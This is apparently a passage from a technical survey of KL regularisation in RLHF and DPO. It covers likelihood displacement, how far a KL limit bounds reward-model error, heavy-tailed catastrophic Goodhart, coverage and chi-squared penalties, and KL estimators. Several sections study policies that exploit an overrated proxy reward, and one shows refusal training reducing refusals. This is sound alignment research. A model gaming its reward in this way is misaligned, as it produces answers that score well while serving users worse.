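Real language models give every answer some probability, however small, so the penalty discourages unlikely answers without ruling them out. If the reference policy gave y₃ one chance in a million, the policy (0.1, 0, 0.9) would have a KL of about 12 nats. At β = 0.1, that is a penalty of 1.2 points of reward. PPO could still end up with such a policy if the reward model overrated y₃ by enough, whereas the DPO loss does not penalize it at all.

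In a synthetic test with eight prompts and eight possible answers, Xu and colleagues saw DPO raise the probability of one unseen answer from 0.11 to 0.23. A reward model trained on the same comparisons also scored some unseen answers too highly, but PPO's KL penalty kept the policy from favouring them.

Song and colleagues object that the three-answer example depends on unrealistic assumptions. It lets the learned reward be wrong by any amount, and it has people prefer y₁ every time, which under Bradley-Terry requires an infinite difference in reward. They prove that the problem remains without these assumptions, because even with bounded rewards, a DPO policy can end up at an infinite reverse KL from the reference policy if the data covers only some of the possible answers.

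Barla and colleagues point out that PPO and DPO both treat a reward estimated from limited data as though it were exact, so both can favour answers whose estimated reward is too high.

### Preferred answers become less likely

Training on a preferred answer often makes it less probable, an effect researchers call likelihood displacement. The margin between the preferred and rejected answers can grow while both lose probability, provided that the rejected one loses more.

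*On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) records an extreme case, in which GPT-2 Medium trained on 100 of Anthropic's comparisons for 1,000 epochs:

| Average log-probability (nats) | Epoch 1 | Epoch 100 | Epoch 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answers | −247.2 | −280.5 | −308.3 |
| Rejected answers | −258.9 | −334.5 | −436.9 |
| Gap | 11.7 | 54.0 | 128.6 |

The log-probability of the preferred answers fell by 61 nats on average, which makes a typical one about 3 × 10²⁶ times less probable. The gradient on the easy pairs vanished, so saturation and drift occurred in the same run. Few developers would train for so long on so little data, but preferred answers commonly become less probable during DPO training.

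Pipano and colleagues tracked the probability of individual preferred answers over four epochs. In the Llama run on Reddit summaries, 99.63% of the answers whose probability fell in the first epoch became less likely again in each of the next three. The decline was less persistent when the researchers trained Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct on UltraFeedback. Of the answers that became less likely in the first epoch of that run, 93.72% did so again in the second, but only 35.57% did so in all three later epochs.

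Pipano and colleagues also show that the DPO loss does not correspond uniquely to the usual KL penalty. The same loss follows from an objective whose penalty covers only the answers in the dataset. For each of those answers, the penalty is proportional to

t · log t, where t = π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)

This is zero at t = 1 but lowest at t = 1/e, or about 0.37. A full KL penalty would also count the answers that gain the lost probability, and their terms would outweigh the reduction. The restricted penalty ignores them, so it is lower when the answers in the dataset are less likely than under the reference model. If some unseen answer has a reward at least as high as those of the dataset answers, the best policy under this objective cuts each dataset answer to about 37% of its reference probability or less. This result describes the optimum of one objective behind the loss and does not show that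 training must reach it.

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, look at the course of training instead. They compare the gradient of the loss with respect to each answer's probability:

( gradient for rejected answer ) / ( gradient for preferred answer ) = − π(y⁺|x) / π(y⁻|x)

Some researchers conclude that DPO turns into a method for suppressing rejected answers, because the rejected answer's gradient dominates as that answer becomes rarer. The preferred answer then becomes less likely too, because the two often share tokens and patterns. However, this argument overstates the imbalance by taking gradients with respect to probabilities. A language model's parameters act on log-probabilities, and with respect to those the two gradients are equal in size and opposite in direction. Both shrink as the margin between the two answers grows. The shared tokens and patterns are therefore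 the more convincing part of the explanation.

In their own small network, with four prompts and ten possible answers, the probability of the preferred answers did rise at first and later fall, while that of the unseen answers increased. The effect was milder when both compared answers started with a high probability, as they would if the policy had generated them.

### How similar answers cause displacement

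In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) reduced the problem to one prompt per run and one-token answers. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. They first ran supervised fine-tuning on the preferred tokens, then applied DPO and recorded the largest drop in the preferred token's probability, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

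| Model | Training pair | Probability of preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | Variants of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | Variants of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | Variants of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | A variant of "No", but also variants of "Yes" |

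The displacement is benign when probability moves to answers that are just as good. Razin and colleagues call it catastrophic when probability moves to much worse answers, which happened in these tests when the preferred and rejected tokens had similar meanings.

The explanation lies in how a model scores tokens. It represents the text so far as a vector, compares this with a vector for each token, and gives higher scores to tokens whose vectors point the same way. A DPO step moves the text's vector in the direction

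(vector of preferred token) − (vector of rejected token)

Suppose that token vectors were positions on a line from negative to affirmative, with "Never" at −1.5, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. Preferring "No" to "Never" gives a direction of −1 − (−1.5) = +0.5, which points towards "Yes". Multiplying each position by 0.5 gives the change in score: −0.75 for "Never", −0.5 for "No" and +0.5 for "Yes". The score of "No" rises relative to "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" rises relative to both. Real token vectors have thousands of dimensions and also change during training, but the same effect can occur whenever the vectors of the preferred and rejected tokens share most of their content.

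For longer answers, the similarity of the model's internal representations also matters. Let H⁺ be the sum of the vectors that the model produces while reading the preferred answer, and H⁻ the sum for the rejected one. Razin and colleagues define the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score as

CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖²

A higher score means the two answers are more similar and predicts a larger fall in the preferred answer's probability. To test this, they ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by score and trained separate models on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. Preferred answers lost more probability in higher-scoring groups and gained probability in the lowest-scoring ones. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, a measure proposed in earlier work, did not predict the falls.

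### When training to refuse reduces refusals

Displacement is most worrying in safety training, where the opposite of the preferred answer may be harmful. Razin and colleagues trained two models, both already fairly cautious, to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers to every request, and a judge model identified refusals, which were preferred to compliance. For over 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals, so another model chose between them.

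DPO training lowered the loss, but the models refused less often. On the training requests, the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT, and it fell similarly on held-out requests. The training had no competing aim, such as helpfulness, that could account for the change. The refusal rate did not fall when the researchers trained on only the 5% of pairs with the least similar answers, which supports their explanation.

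The compared answers came from the models themselves, so on-policy data does not reliably protect against displacement. In Yan and colleagues' small network, such data seemed to reduce displacement because both answers start with a high probability. But two answers from the same model may also be very similar, which makes displacement worse.

Where the lost probability goes is still partly unclear. Yan and colleagues describe it as dispersing at random among unseen answers. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports that in Pythia-410M it concentrated in outputs that were already likely. Razin and colleagues can predict which single tokens will gain probability, but consider it hard to say in general which kinds of longer answers will gain it.

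### How much of the fall is to be expected

A falling probability for preferred answers is not in itself a sign of failure. Developers often create the reference policy by supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers, so that its own answers resemble them. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the average log-ratio on preferred answers is then roughly

average of log( π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x) ) ≈ − KL( π_ref ‖ π )

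The right-hand side is minus the forward KL, so almost any movement away from the reference policy lowers the average, including movement towards better answers.

Rafailov and colleagues plotted win rates against an estimate of forward KL based on this average, and quality again rose before it fell. The preferred answers therefore lost probability as the summaries improved and continued to lose it as they got worse. The approximation is weaker when the preferred answers come from other models, because the reference policy may rarely produce anything like them. In that case, their probability can rise.

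Song and colleagues argue that the fall can even be desirable. If the best answer to a prompt is missing from the dataset, both compared answers should lose probability to it. This can happen if the model generalises correctly from the comparisons to unseen answers. Otherwise, DPO may raise the probability of poor answers instead. Razin and colleagues likewise take DPO's success at general instruction following as a sign that displacement is often benign in that setting.

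The risk therefore depends on how many good alternatives exist. A Reddit post has many acceptable summaries, so if one loses probability, another may well gain it. Mathematics problems have few correct answers, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several studies in which DPO tended to reduce performance on mathematics and reasoning.

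## What does a KL limit guarantee about the true reward?

A limit on KL divergence restricts how far any average over the policy's answers can move. That includes the average error of the proxy reward, which is what rises when a policy exploits its reward model. If an answer's error is its proxy reward minus its true reward, training changes the average true reward by

(change in average proxy reward) − (change in average error)

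Developers can track the proxy reward during training but not its error. A bound on the error lets them calculate a minimum change in the true reward. If the proxy reward has risen by 3 points and the average error has risen by at most 2, the true reward has risen by at least 1. The strength of the bound depends on what one assumes about errors on answers that the reference policy rarely gives.

### Bounds for errors without extreme values

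The simplest assumption is that all errors lie in an interval of length B. The total variation between two policies is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one into the other. At worst, all of it moves from answers with the lowest error to answers with the highest, which changes the average error by B times the total variation. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, puts the total variation at no more than √(KL/2). Therefore

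change in average error ≤ B · √(KL/2)

At 0.5 nats the average error can move by at most half the interval. At 2 nats the bound equals the whole interval, so it no longer excludes anything. The assumption is also unrealistic for most reward models. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, points out that reward model scores come from a linear output layer and have no fixed maximum.

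A weaker assumption is that large errors are possible but become rare at least as fast as under a normal distribution. Let f be the error and μ its average under the reference policy. The error is sub-Gaussian with scale σ (here a number, not the logistic function) if, for every λ,

log E_ref[ e^(λ(f − μ)) ] ≤ λ²σ²/2

For a normal distribution the two sides are equal, and σ is the standard deviation.

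The Donsker-Varadhan formula links this condition to KL. It follows from the same algebra as the best policy under the KL penalty. For any function h, let π_h be the reference policy with each probability multiplied by e^h and rescaled. Then

KL( π ‖ π_ref ) − E_π[h] = KL( π ‖ π_h ) − log E_ref[ e^h ]

The KL term on the right is never negative, so

E_π[h] ≤ KL( π ‖ π_ref ) + log E_ref[ e^h ]

Setting h = λ(f − μ), with λ positive, and dividing by λ gives

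E_π[f] − μ ≤ KL/λ + λσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at λ = √(2·KL)/σ, where it equals

√( 2σ² · KL )

With σ = 1 and a KL of 8 nats, the average error can rise by at most 4 points. If the proxy reward has risen by 5, the true reward has therefore risen by at least 1, but if the proxy has risen by 3, the true reward may have fallen by as much as 1. Pinsker's bound is a special case, because an error confined to an interval of length B is sub-Gaussian with σ = B/2.

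The square-root bound is the tightest possible without further assumptions, because a policy that reweights answers by their error alone reaches it exactly when errors are normally distributed. At a KL divergence of 8 nats, the reference policy exceeds such a policy's average error in about one of every 30,000 answers.

Training on a useful proxy does less damage than that. By Gao and colleagues' formula for independent, normally distributed noise, half of any gain in the proxy is a gain in the true reward when the noise and the true reward have equal variances. If both have a standard deviation of 1, the best policy for the proxy at a KL divergence of 8 nats raises the proxy by 5.7 points and the true reward by 2.8. The bound guarantees a true gain of only 1.7 points.

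Mroueh applies the same inequality to the proxy reward. This explains why earlier experiments found that gains in proxy reward grew roughly with √KL, and it sets a ceiling on those gains that no algorithm can exceed. If high rewards are somewhat more common than under a normal distribution (sub-gamma tails), the ceiling rises by c · KL, where c is a second scale parameter. With σ = c = 1, the ceiling at 8 nats is 12 points instead of 4.

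Mroueh also derives an upper bound on the true reward: √(2σ² · KL) minus a term proportional to a KL divergence. Its shape resembles the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-n. But the decline comes from the derivation's assumption that the proxy overrates answers more as the policy moves away from the reference policy.

### An exact formula for the gain

A more recent result replaces the ceiling with an equality. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, consider the best policy under the KL penalty. Its reward for an answer is β log( π_opt / π_ref ) plus a constant for the prompt. Averaging this over π_opt, averaging it over π_ref, and subtracting gives

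gain in proxy reward = β · [ KL( π_opt ‖ π_ref ) + KL( π_ref ‖ π_opt ) ]

In the three-answer example at β = 1, the reverse KL is 1.43 and the forward KL is 0.65. Their sum, 2.08, equals the rise in average proxy reward from 0.55 to 2.63. For normally distributed rewards, the two divergences are equal and the formula reduces to the square-root law.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also give the change in any other reward, including the true one:

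gain in true reward = Cov_ref( true reward, e^(proxy reward/β) / Z )

The covariance is over the reference policy's answers. Optimisation raises the true reward as long as the answers with the largest weights are better than average. As β falls, a few answers with extreme proxy scores receive most of the weight, and the gain depends on their true reward. In the three-answer example, the covariance at β = 1 is −0.09, which matches the fall in true reward from 0.50 to 0.41.

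A developer could in principle estimate this before training by sampling from the reference policy and having people score the samples. But the samples have to include the answers that dominate the optimum, which takes roughly e^KL draws per prompt, or about 3,000 at 8 nats and nearly 500 million at 20 nats.

The formula describes the ideal policy, and trained policies fall short of it. When Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared methods on safety and summarisation tasks, best-of-n came close to the theoretical limit on reward at a given KL, while PPO, GRPO and DPO stayed well below it.

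### Rare answers are cheap

KL is an average, so a large change to a small share of answers costs little. Suppose the reference policy gives some kind of answer with probability q, and training raises this to α without changing anything else about the two groups of answers. The cost is

KL = α · log( α/q ) + (1 − α) · log( (1 − α)/(1 − q) )

Raising the total probability of a group of answers from one in a million to 10% makes them 100,000 times as likely, which is a log-ratio of 11.5 nats. The KL divergence averages the log-ratio over the new policy's answers, so this group contributes a tenth of 11.5, or 1.15 nats. The other 90% of answers become slightly less likely and contribute −0.09, so the total is about 1.06 nats.

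No policy can reach a frequency of 10% with a smaller KL divergence, so the formula also gives the highest frequency that a KL limit permits. The table compares this maximum with the two earlier bounds.

| KL per answer (nats) | Pinsker limit on the error, as a share of its range | Sub-Gaussian limit on the error | Highest possible frequency of a one-in-a-million answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 1.0σ | 5% |
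| 1.06 | 73% | 1.5σ | 10% |
| 2 | 100% | 2.0σ | 18% |
| 5.9 | 100% | 3.4σ | 48% |
| 10 | 100% | 4.5σ | 76% |
| 54 | 100% | 10.4σ | 100% |

The values of 5.9 and 10 nats are usually quoted for choosing the best of 1,000 and 60,000 answers, respectively. One of Kruzhilov's DPO runs averaged 0.54 nats per token, which comes to 54 nats for a 100-token answer. At these values Pinsker's bound is useless. The sub-Gaussian bound still holds but is loose, since it allows the average error to rise by several times its normal spread. Keeping the probability of a one-in-a-million answer below one in a thousand would take a KL limit of about 0.006 nats, which would leave almost no room for useful training.

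Averaging over prompts loosens the limit further. A run with an average KL of 1 nat could have a KL of 20 nats on 5% of its prompts and zero on the rest.

KL limits are weak for rare failures partly because KL reduces two distributions to a single number. *Integral Probability Boundaries* (Kulynych and Asoodeh, 2026) replaces the single worst-case gap with a curve that depends on how often an event occurs under the reference policy. For two normal distributions whose means are one standard deviation apart, the KL is 0.5 nats. If an event has a one-in-a-million chance under the reference policy, Pinsker's bound allows its probability to rise to 50%, and the best limit from KL alone is 5%. The curve gives a limit of 0.009% because it uses the whole distribution of probability ratios.

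To estimate the curve, Kulynych and Asoodeh sample answers from the reference policy, calculate each answer's probability ratio, sort the ratios and add them up from the largest. The worst-case sampling error grows with the largest possible ratio, so the method is least reliable for policies that have concentrated on answers that are rare under the reference policy.

The guarantee also depends on where the reference policy comes from. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) shows that when the reference policy imitates a trusted one, such as a careful human, a small KL from the imitation does not ensure a small KL from the trusted policy. An imitator that is uncertain about unfamiliar situations leaves some probability on behaviour that the trusted policy would never show, and an optimiser can raise that probability with little increase in KL. When the imitator is an ideal Bayesian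 learner, only a fairly tight KL limit stops the policy from reaching near-maximal reward. The required limit loosens extremely slowly as the imitator gets more training data.

### When the error has a heavy tail

The harm a rare answer can do depends on how large its error can be. If errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the worst one-in-a-million answers have an average error of about 5. Giving them 10% of the probability raises the overall average error by 0.5. Under a Student t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled to the same standard deviation, those answers have an average error of about 90, and the same change raises the overall average by 9. The KL is 1.06 nats in both cases.

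A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of a value above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a heavy-tailed error defeats any KL limit. Their construction gives a total probability of c/t to answers whose error exceeds t. The average error then rises by at least about c, while the KL is at most about

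(c/t) · log( 1 / P_ref(error > t) )

With a heavy tail, the logarithm in the KL divergence grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks towards zero as t increases. For an unscaled t-distribution with three degrees of freedom and c = 5, putting 5% of the probability on errors above 100 gives a KL divergence of 0.49 nats, while putting 0.05% on errors above 10,000 gives 0.009 nats. Both raise the average error by about 7.5. With a normal tail, the logarithm grows with t², so the KL divergence rises as t increases.

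Because c can be arbitrarily large, some policies have arbitrarily high proxy reward and a KL close to zero. If the true reward is light-tailed, such a small KL can hardly change its average, so these policies are no better than the reference. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The penalised objective has no finite maximum in this case, because Z, the average of e^(reward/β), is infinite for every β.

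The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL would both keep growing, which might also improve true quality. They add that a light-tailed or bounded reward prevents the catastrophe. But capping the reward can create a new error when real outcomes are heavy-tailed. For example, a stock-trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to avoid very large losses.

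If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, the penalty works, in that lowering β always raises the average true reward. The optimal policy weights each answer by e^(proxy/β), which equals e^(true reward/β) times e^(error/β). Because the error is independent of the true reward, the second factor doesn't change how the true reward is distributed. At a given β, the average true reward is therefore the same as with a perfect proxy, but the KL is higher. In the example with equal spreads, the KL is 8 nats instead of 4.

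Independence is a strong condition, and light tails are not enough without it. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true reward is normal with standard deviation 1. The error averages zero at every level of true reward, but it has a standard deviation of 2 when the true reward is between −1 and 1, and is always zero otherwise. The highest proxy scores then come from middling answers with large positive errors. Kwa and colleagues give the limiting true reward as 0, but it is actually 1, because the better middling answers need a smaller error to reach a high score. The true reward still levels off at 1, however hard one optimises.

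This example seems to conflict with *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025), which finds that dependence between goal and error does not change the nature of the effect when both are light-tailed. The results may concern different quantities. Kwa and colleagues follow the average true reward, while the earlier *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies the correlation between goal and measure. Both lines of work agree that heavy-tailed errors are the dangerous ones. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the tail determines whether over-optimisation is merely useless or harmful.

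To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling-7B-alpha and one built on Pythia-1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 texts generated by Llama-7B-chat with Starling. The scores looked approximately normal for the Pythia model on random tokens and for Starling on Llama's texts. The evidence for Starling on random tokens was ambiguous, because one outlier might indicate a heavy tail.

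They also searched for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one scored only about 1.9 points above average, and its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama and raise the average score by about 0.02 points.

These tests cover two small models and measure the proxy reward as a whole. A light-tailed proxy suggests a light-tailed error but does not prove it, and a stronger search might find higher scores. If the finding holds more generally, heavy tails do not explain the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suspect instead that the error and true quality are dependent, so that features that raise the error also lower true quality. They conclude that the KL penalty cannot be the only reason RLHF works as well as it does.

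### Coverage and the chi-squared penalty

In practice, comparison data cannot reveal the scale σ. Suppose a reward model is right about every answer except one kind, which the reference policy gives once in a million answers and the model overrates by 10 points. The root-mean-square error on the reference policy's answers is only 0.01, and a sample of 100,000 answers has a 90% chance of containing none of the overrated kind. Yet the smallest σ that satisfies the sub-Gaussian condition is about 1.9, because the condition depends on the answers with extreme errors.

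A guarantee based on the measurable error needs a different notion of distance. Coverage is the degree to which the data include the answers that a policy would give. The coverage coefficient expresses it as

C = E_π[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]

A lower value means better coverage. C equals 1 when the policies are identical and otherwise exceeds 1 by the chi-squared divergence. Let ε be the root-mean-square error under the reference policy, after subtracting the average error. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

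change in average error ≤ √C · ε

If the policy raises the probability of the overrated answers to 10%, C is about 10,000, and the limit is 100 × 0.01 = 1 point. The actual rise is also 1 point, yet the KL is still only 1.06 nats.

Offline methods need coverage because they never receive new labels for answers outside the data. DPO is offline in this sense, and so is PPO with a fixed reward model, because the scores for its new answers still come from old comparisons. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan et al., 2024) distinguishes two kinds of guarantee. The first requires all-policy coverage, which means the data must cover every policy that training could produce. The second requires only single-policy coverage, which means that if the data cover one good policy, the trained policy will do nearly as well as that one. Earlier theory gives PPO and DPO only the first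 kind.

Huang and colleagues use an example with one prompt and four answers to show why the KL penalty is too weak for the second kind. The data are n comparisons between answers from the reference policy.

| Answer | Reference probability | True reward | A wrong reward that also fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Rare and good | 1/(2n) | 1 | 0 |
| Rare and bad | 1/(2n) | 0 | 1 |
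| Common and bad | (n − 2)/(2n) | 0 | 0 |

With a probability of about 13%, neither rare answer appears in the data. The two rewards then fit the data equally well, and the method may pick the wrong one. It cannot identify the rare good answer, but the data do show that the safe answer beats the common bad one, so a sound method should at least choose the safe answer.

With n = 1,000, β = 0.05 and the wrong reward, the best policy under the KL penalty gives the rare bad answer a probability of 95.7%. The safe answer falls from 50% to 4.3%, even though it is the best answer in the data. This is another way a preferred answer can lose probability. If the penalty is β · (C/2 + KL) instead, the rare bad answer gets 0.5% and the safe one 99.5%.

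The difference comes from how fast an answer's probability can grow with its reward. For rewards between 0 and R, the best policy under the KL penalty can multiply that probability by up to about e^(R/β). Adding the chi-squared term lowers this limit to about 1 + R/β. In the example, the two limits are 485 million and 21.

Raising β helps under the KL penalty, but it also pulls the policy back towards the common bad answer. At the best setting, β = 0.14, the policy's true reward is about 0.03 below that of always giving the safe answer, compared with 0.003 for the chi-squared version at β = 0.05. DPO therefore has a reasonable β in this small example, but one would have to know it in advance. Huang and colleagues use a more elaborate construction to show that in general no β protects DPO.

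The chi-squared penalty gives a guarantee because it can cover the possible error of the reward model. For any β,

√C · ε ≤ β · C/2 + ε²/(2β)

The last term is the same for every policy, so maximising the proxy reward minus β · C/2 maximises a lower bound on the true reward. Researchers call this approach pessimism because it scores each policy by the lowest reward consistent with the data. KL cannot replace C in the inequality, because C can be very large even when KL is small.

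From this, Huang and colleagues prove that a DPO-like training method with the combined penalty falls short of any chosen policy by at most a constant times √(C/n), where C is that policy's coverage coefficient. Choosing the ideal β requires knowing C; otherwise, the guarantee weakens to C/√n. The constant contains e^(2R), which is about 22,000 for rewards that range over 5 points. The bound describes how the shortfall shrinks with more data, but it is far too loose to predict the shortfall in a real run.

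KL regularisation can also achieve single-policy coverage if a separate term supplies the pessimism. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) combines a KL penalty with a pessimistic allowance for uncertainty in the reward. The number of samples needed grows in proportion to the coverage coefficient of a single policy, and the paper proves that this dependence is unavoidable with KL. The dependence disappears for a class of more strongly curved penalties. These results are for reward minus the penalty, which is an easier target than true reward alone.

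Even perfect coverage does not remove errors that come from how the reward is defined. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) studies users with different preferences, each described by their own Bradley-Terry model. RLHF fits a single reward to all of them. If the two answers in a pair are not sampled independently, the average user's satisfaction can be arbitrarily far below the best possible under the same KL limit, even with unlimited comparisons. In this analysis, DPO is equivalent to RLHF and has the same problem.

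### The KL of best-of-n sampling

The formula for the KL of best-of-n sampling comes from ranking all possible answers by reward on a scale from 0 to 1, so that an answer from the reference policy is equally likely to fall anywhere. The best of n answers has rank u with density n·u^(n−1), because the other n − 1 answers must all rank lower. Averaging the log-ratio gives

∫ n·u^(n−1) · log( n·u^(n−1) ) du = log n − (n − 1)/n

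Many papers treat this upper bound as the exact KL. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that the bound can be far too high. If a prompt has two equally likely answers, one better than the other, best-of-n soon picks the better one almost every time as n grows. The KL never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the bound is 5.9 nats at n = 1,000 and keeps growing.

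The formula fails there because the n samples contain repeats. Beirami and colleagues show that if no answer has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the KL by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For n = 1,000 and answers no more likely than one in a billion, the error is at most 0.002 nats. The formula is therefore accurate for long, varied answers but can be badly wrong for a prompt with a one-word reply. Mroueh proves that it is exact when rewards vary continuously and no two answers share the same reward.

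Best-of-n also cannot make any answer more than n times as likely, because an answer has to appear among the n samples to be chosen. Its KL doesn't show this protection. Choosing the best of 1,000 gives a one-in-a-million answer at most one time in a thousand, whereas another policy with the same KL of 5.9 nats could give it 48% of the time. By Mroueh's formula for the chi-squared divergence, the coverage coefficient of best-of-1,000 is no more than about 500. The other policy's would be about 230,000.

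## How is KL measured during training, and which readings signal trouble?

The guarantees above treat KL as a known number, but nobody can calculate it exactly in a real run. KL is defined as a sum over every possible answer, and this sum has infinitely many terms because text has no maximum length (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025, *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*). Developers therefore estimate KL from a sample of the policy's answers. The estimate can be too noisy to use, and even an accurate one can give the penalty the wrong gradient.

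### Three estimates from one sample

Most training code estimates KL token by token and adds up the results. For a token sampled from the policy, let r be its probability under the reference policy divided by its probability under the policy. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compares three estimates:

k1 = −log r

k2 = ½ (log r)²

k3 = r − 1 − log r

k1 is the log-ratio from the definition of KL, so its average equals the KL, although single values can be negative. k3 adds r − 1 to k1, which doesn't change the average because r − 1 averages zero over tokens sampled from the policy. k3 is never negative, because log r never exceeds r − 1. k2 is also never negative, but its average is close to the KL only when the two policies are similar.

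Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens. The policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and the reference policy gives them 0.25 and 0.75. The true KL is

0.5 · log( 0.5/0.25 ) + 0.5 · log( 0.5/0.75 ) = 0.144 nats

| | First token | Second token | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| k1 | 0.693 | −0.405 | 0.144 | 0.549 |
| k2 | 0.240 | 0.082 | 0.161 | 0.079 |
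| k3 | 0.193 | 0.095 | 0.144 | 0.049 |

Both k1 and k3 average 0.144, but k3 varies far less from token to token. Schulman found a similar difference with two normal distributions whose true KL was 0.005. The standard deviation of k1 was 20 times the true value, compared with 1.42 times for k3. Reducing the typical error to 10% would take about 40,000 samples with k1 and 200 with k3. When the true KL was 0.5, the standard deviations were close (2 times the true value for k1 and 1.7 times for k3), and k2's average was 25% too high.

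k3 becomes noisier than k1 when the trained policy is far from the reference policy. The ratio r has no upper limit, and it is enormous for text that the reference policy often produces but the trained policy now almost never produces. Such text rarely appears in a sample, but when it does, it dominates the average. For normal distributions with equal variance, k3 is noisier once the KL exceeds about 0.63 nats. The KL at a single token is commonly below that, while the KL of a whole answer is often far above it.

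Amini and colleagues show that k3 can estimate KL badly over whole answers. They used DPO to train GPT-2, a small language model, to write positive film reviews, then sampled 4,000 continuations for each of 512 prompts. With one continuation per prompt, k1 gave an average KL of 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16, while k3 gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. The extreme values often came from negative reviews, to which the original model had assigned high probability. In theory k3 has the right average, and the researchers attribute the shortfall to numerical instability.

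Amini and colleagues' estimator samples text as usual, but at each position it calculates the exact KL between the two models' next-token distributions by summing over the vocabulary. In the two-token case it returns 0.144 every time. For longer text, the estimate varies only with the earlier tokens the policy sampled. It is never negative and never noisier than k1, and in the GPT-2 test its standard deviation was 0.11. When Amini and colleagues also used the method to calculate the penalty's gradient in RLHF, results varied less across five runs. They trained 18 models with each method at different values of β, and the new method produced 76% of the models with the best trade-offs between reward and KL.

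### Per token or per answer?

Published KL values are often hard to compare because some are per token and others are per answer. For example, 0.1 nats per token over 300 tokens is 30 nats per answer. One of Kruzhilov's DPO runs had a KL of 0.54 nats per token, and at that rate a 13-token answer would already exceed Amini and colleagues' 6.76 nats per answer, even though 6.76 looks like much more drift.

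Either unit can also be misread during a run. If answers lengthen from 300 to 600 tokens while per-token KL stays at 0.1 nats, per-answer KL doubles to 60 nats. The per-token average can hide a large change at one important position. A shift of 5 nats at the token that decides between refusing and complying adds less than 0.02 nats per token to a 300-token answer. Recording answer length and both KL figures avoids these confusions.

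The measured KL also depends on which reference policy the code uses. Some developers periodically replace the reference policy with the current one. Each reset returns the measured KL to zero without undoing any drift, so only the KL from the original reference policy measures how far the model has moved in total. Ackermann and colleagues show that k rounds of training with such resets have the same theoretical optimum as a single run with β divided by k.

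### An accurate estimate can give a wrong gradient

The penalty in PPO or GRPO needs more than the value of the KL. It needs the gradient, which tells the optimiser how to change the policy to reduce the KL. KL depends on the policy in two ways, through the log-ratio of each answer and through how often the policy gives that answer. For any unbiased estimate k, the gradient therefore has two parts:

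∇KL = E[ ∇k ] + E[ k · ∇log π ]

Adding the estimate to the loss and using automatic differentiation gives only the first part, while subtracting the estimate from the reward gives only the second.

With k1, the first part averages to zero because the policy cannot make one token more likely without making others less likely. The second part is the whole gradient, so putting k1 in the reward is correct, while putting it in the loss adds noise but no penalty. With k3, the first part is the gradient of forward KL at each token. Putting k3 in the reward gives only the second part, which is the gradient of reverse KL minus that of forward KL.

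Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained language models with all four combinations in *A Comedy of Estimators*. The table shows their results beside the average gradient with respect to the first token's score in two-token examples. A positive number means that the penalty lowers the first token's probability towards the reference value, as it should.

| Estimate and position | Gradient, policy 50% and reference 25% | Gradient, policy 90% and reference 50% | Training result |
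|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward (correct gradient) | 0.275 | 0.198 | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | 0 | 0 | Unstable |
| k3 in the reward | 0.025 | −0.202 | Collapsed |
| k3 in the loss (GRPO's usual form) | 0.250 | 0.400 | Stable |

Because the number is negative, k3 in the reward pushes the policy away from the reference. In that example, the policy gives the second token a probability of 10%, against 50% under the reference policy. k3 is 2.39 for the second token and 0.14 for the first, so the penalty is largest when the policy chooses the token that it already chooses too rarely.

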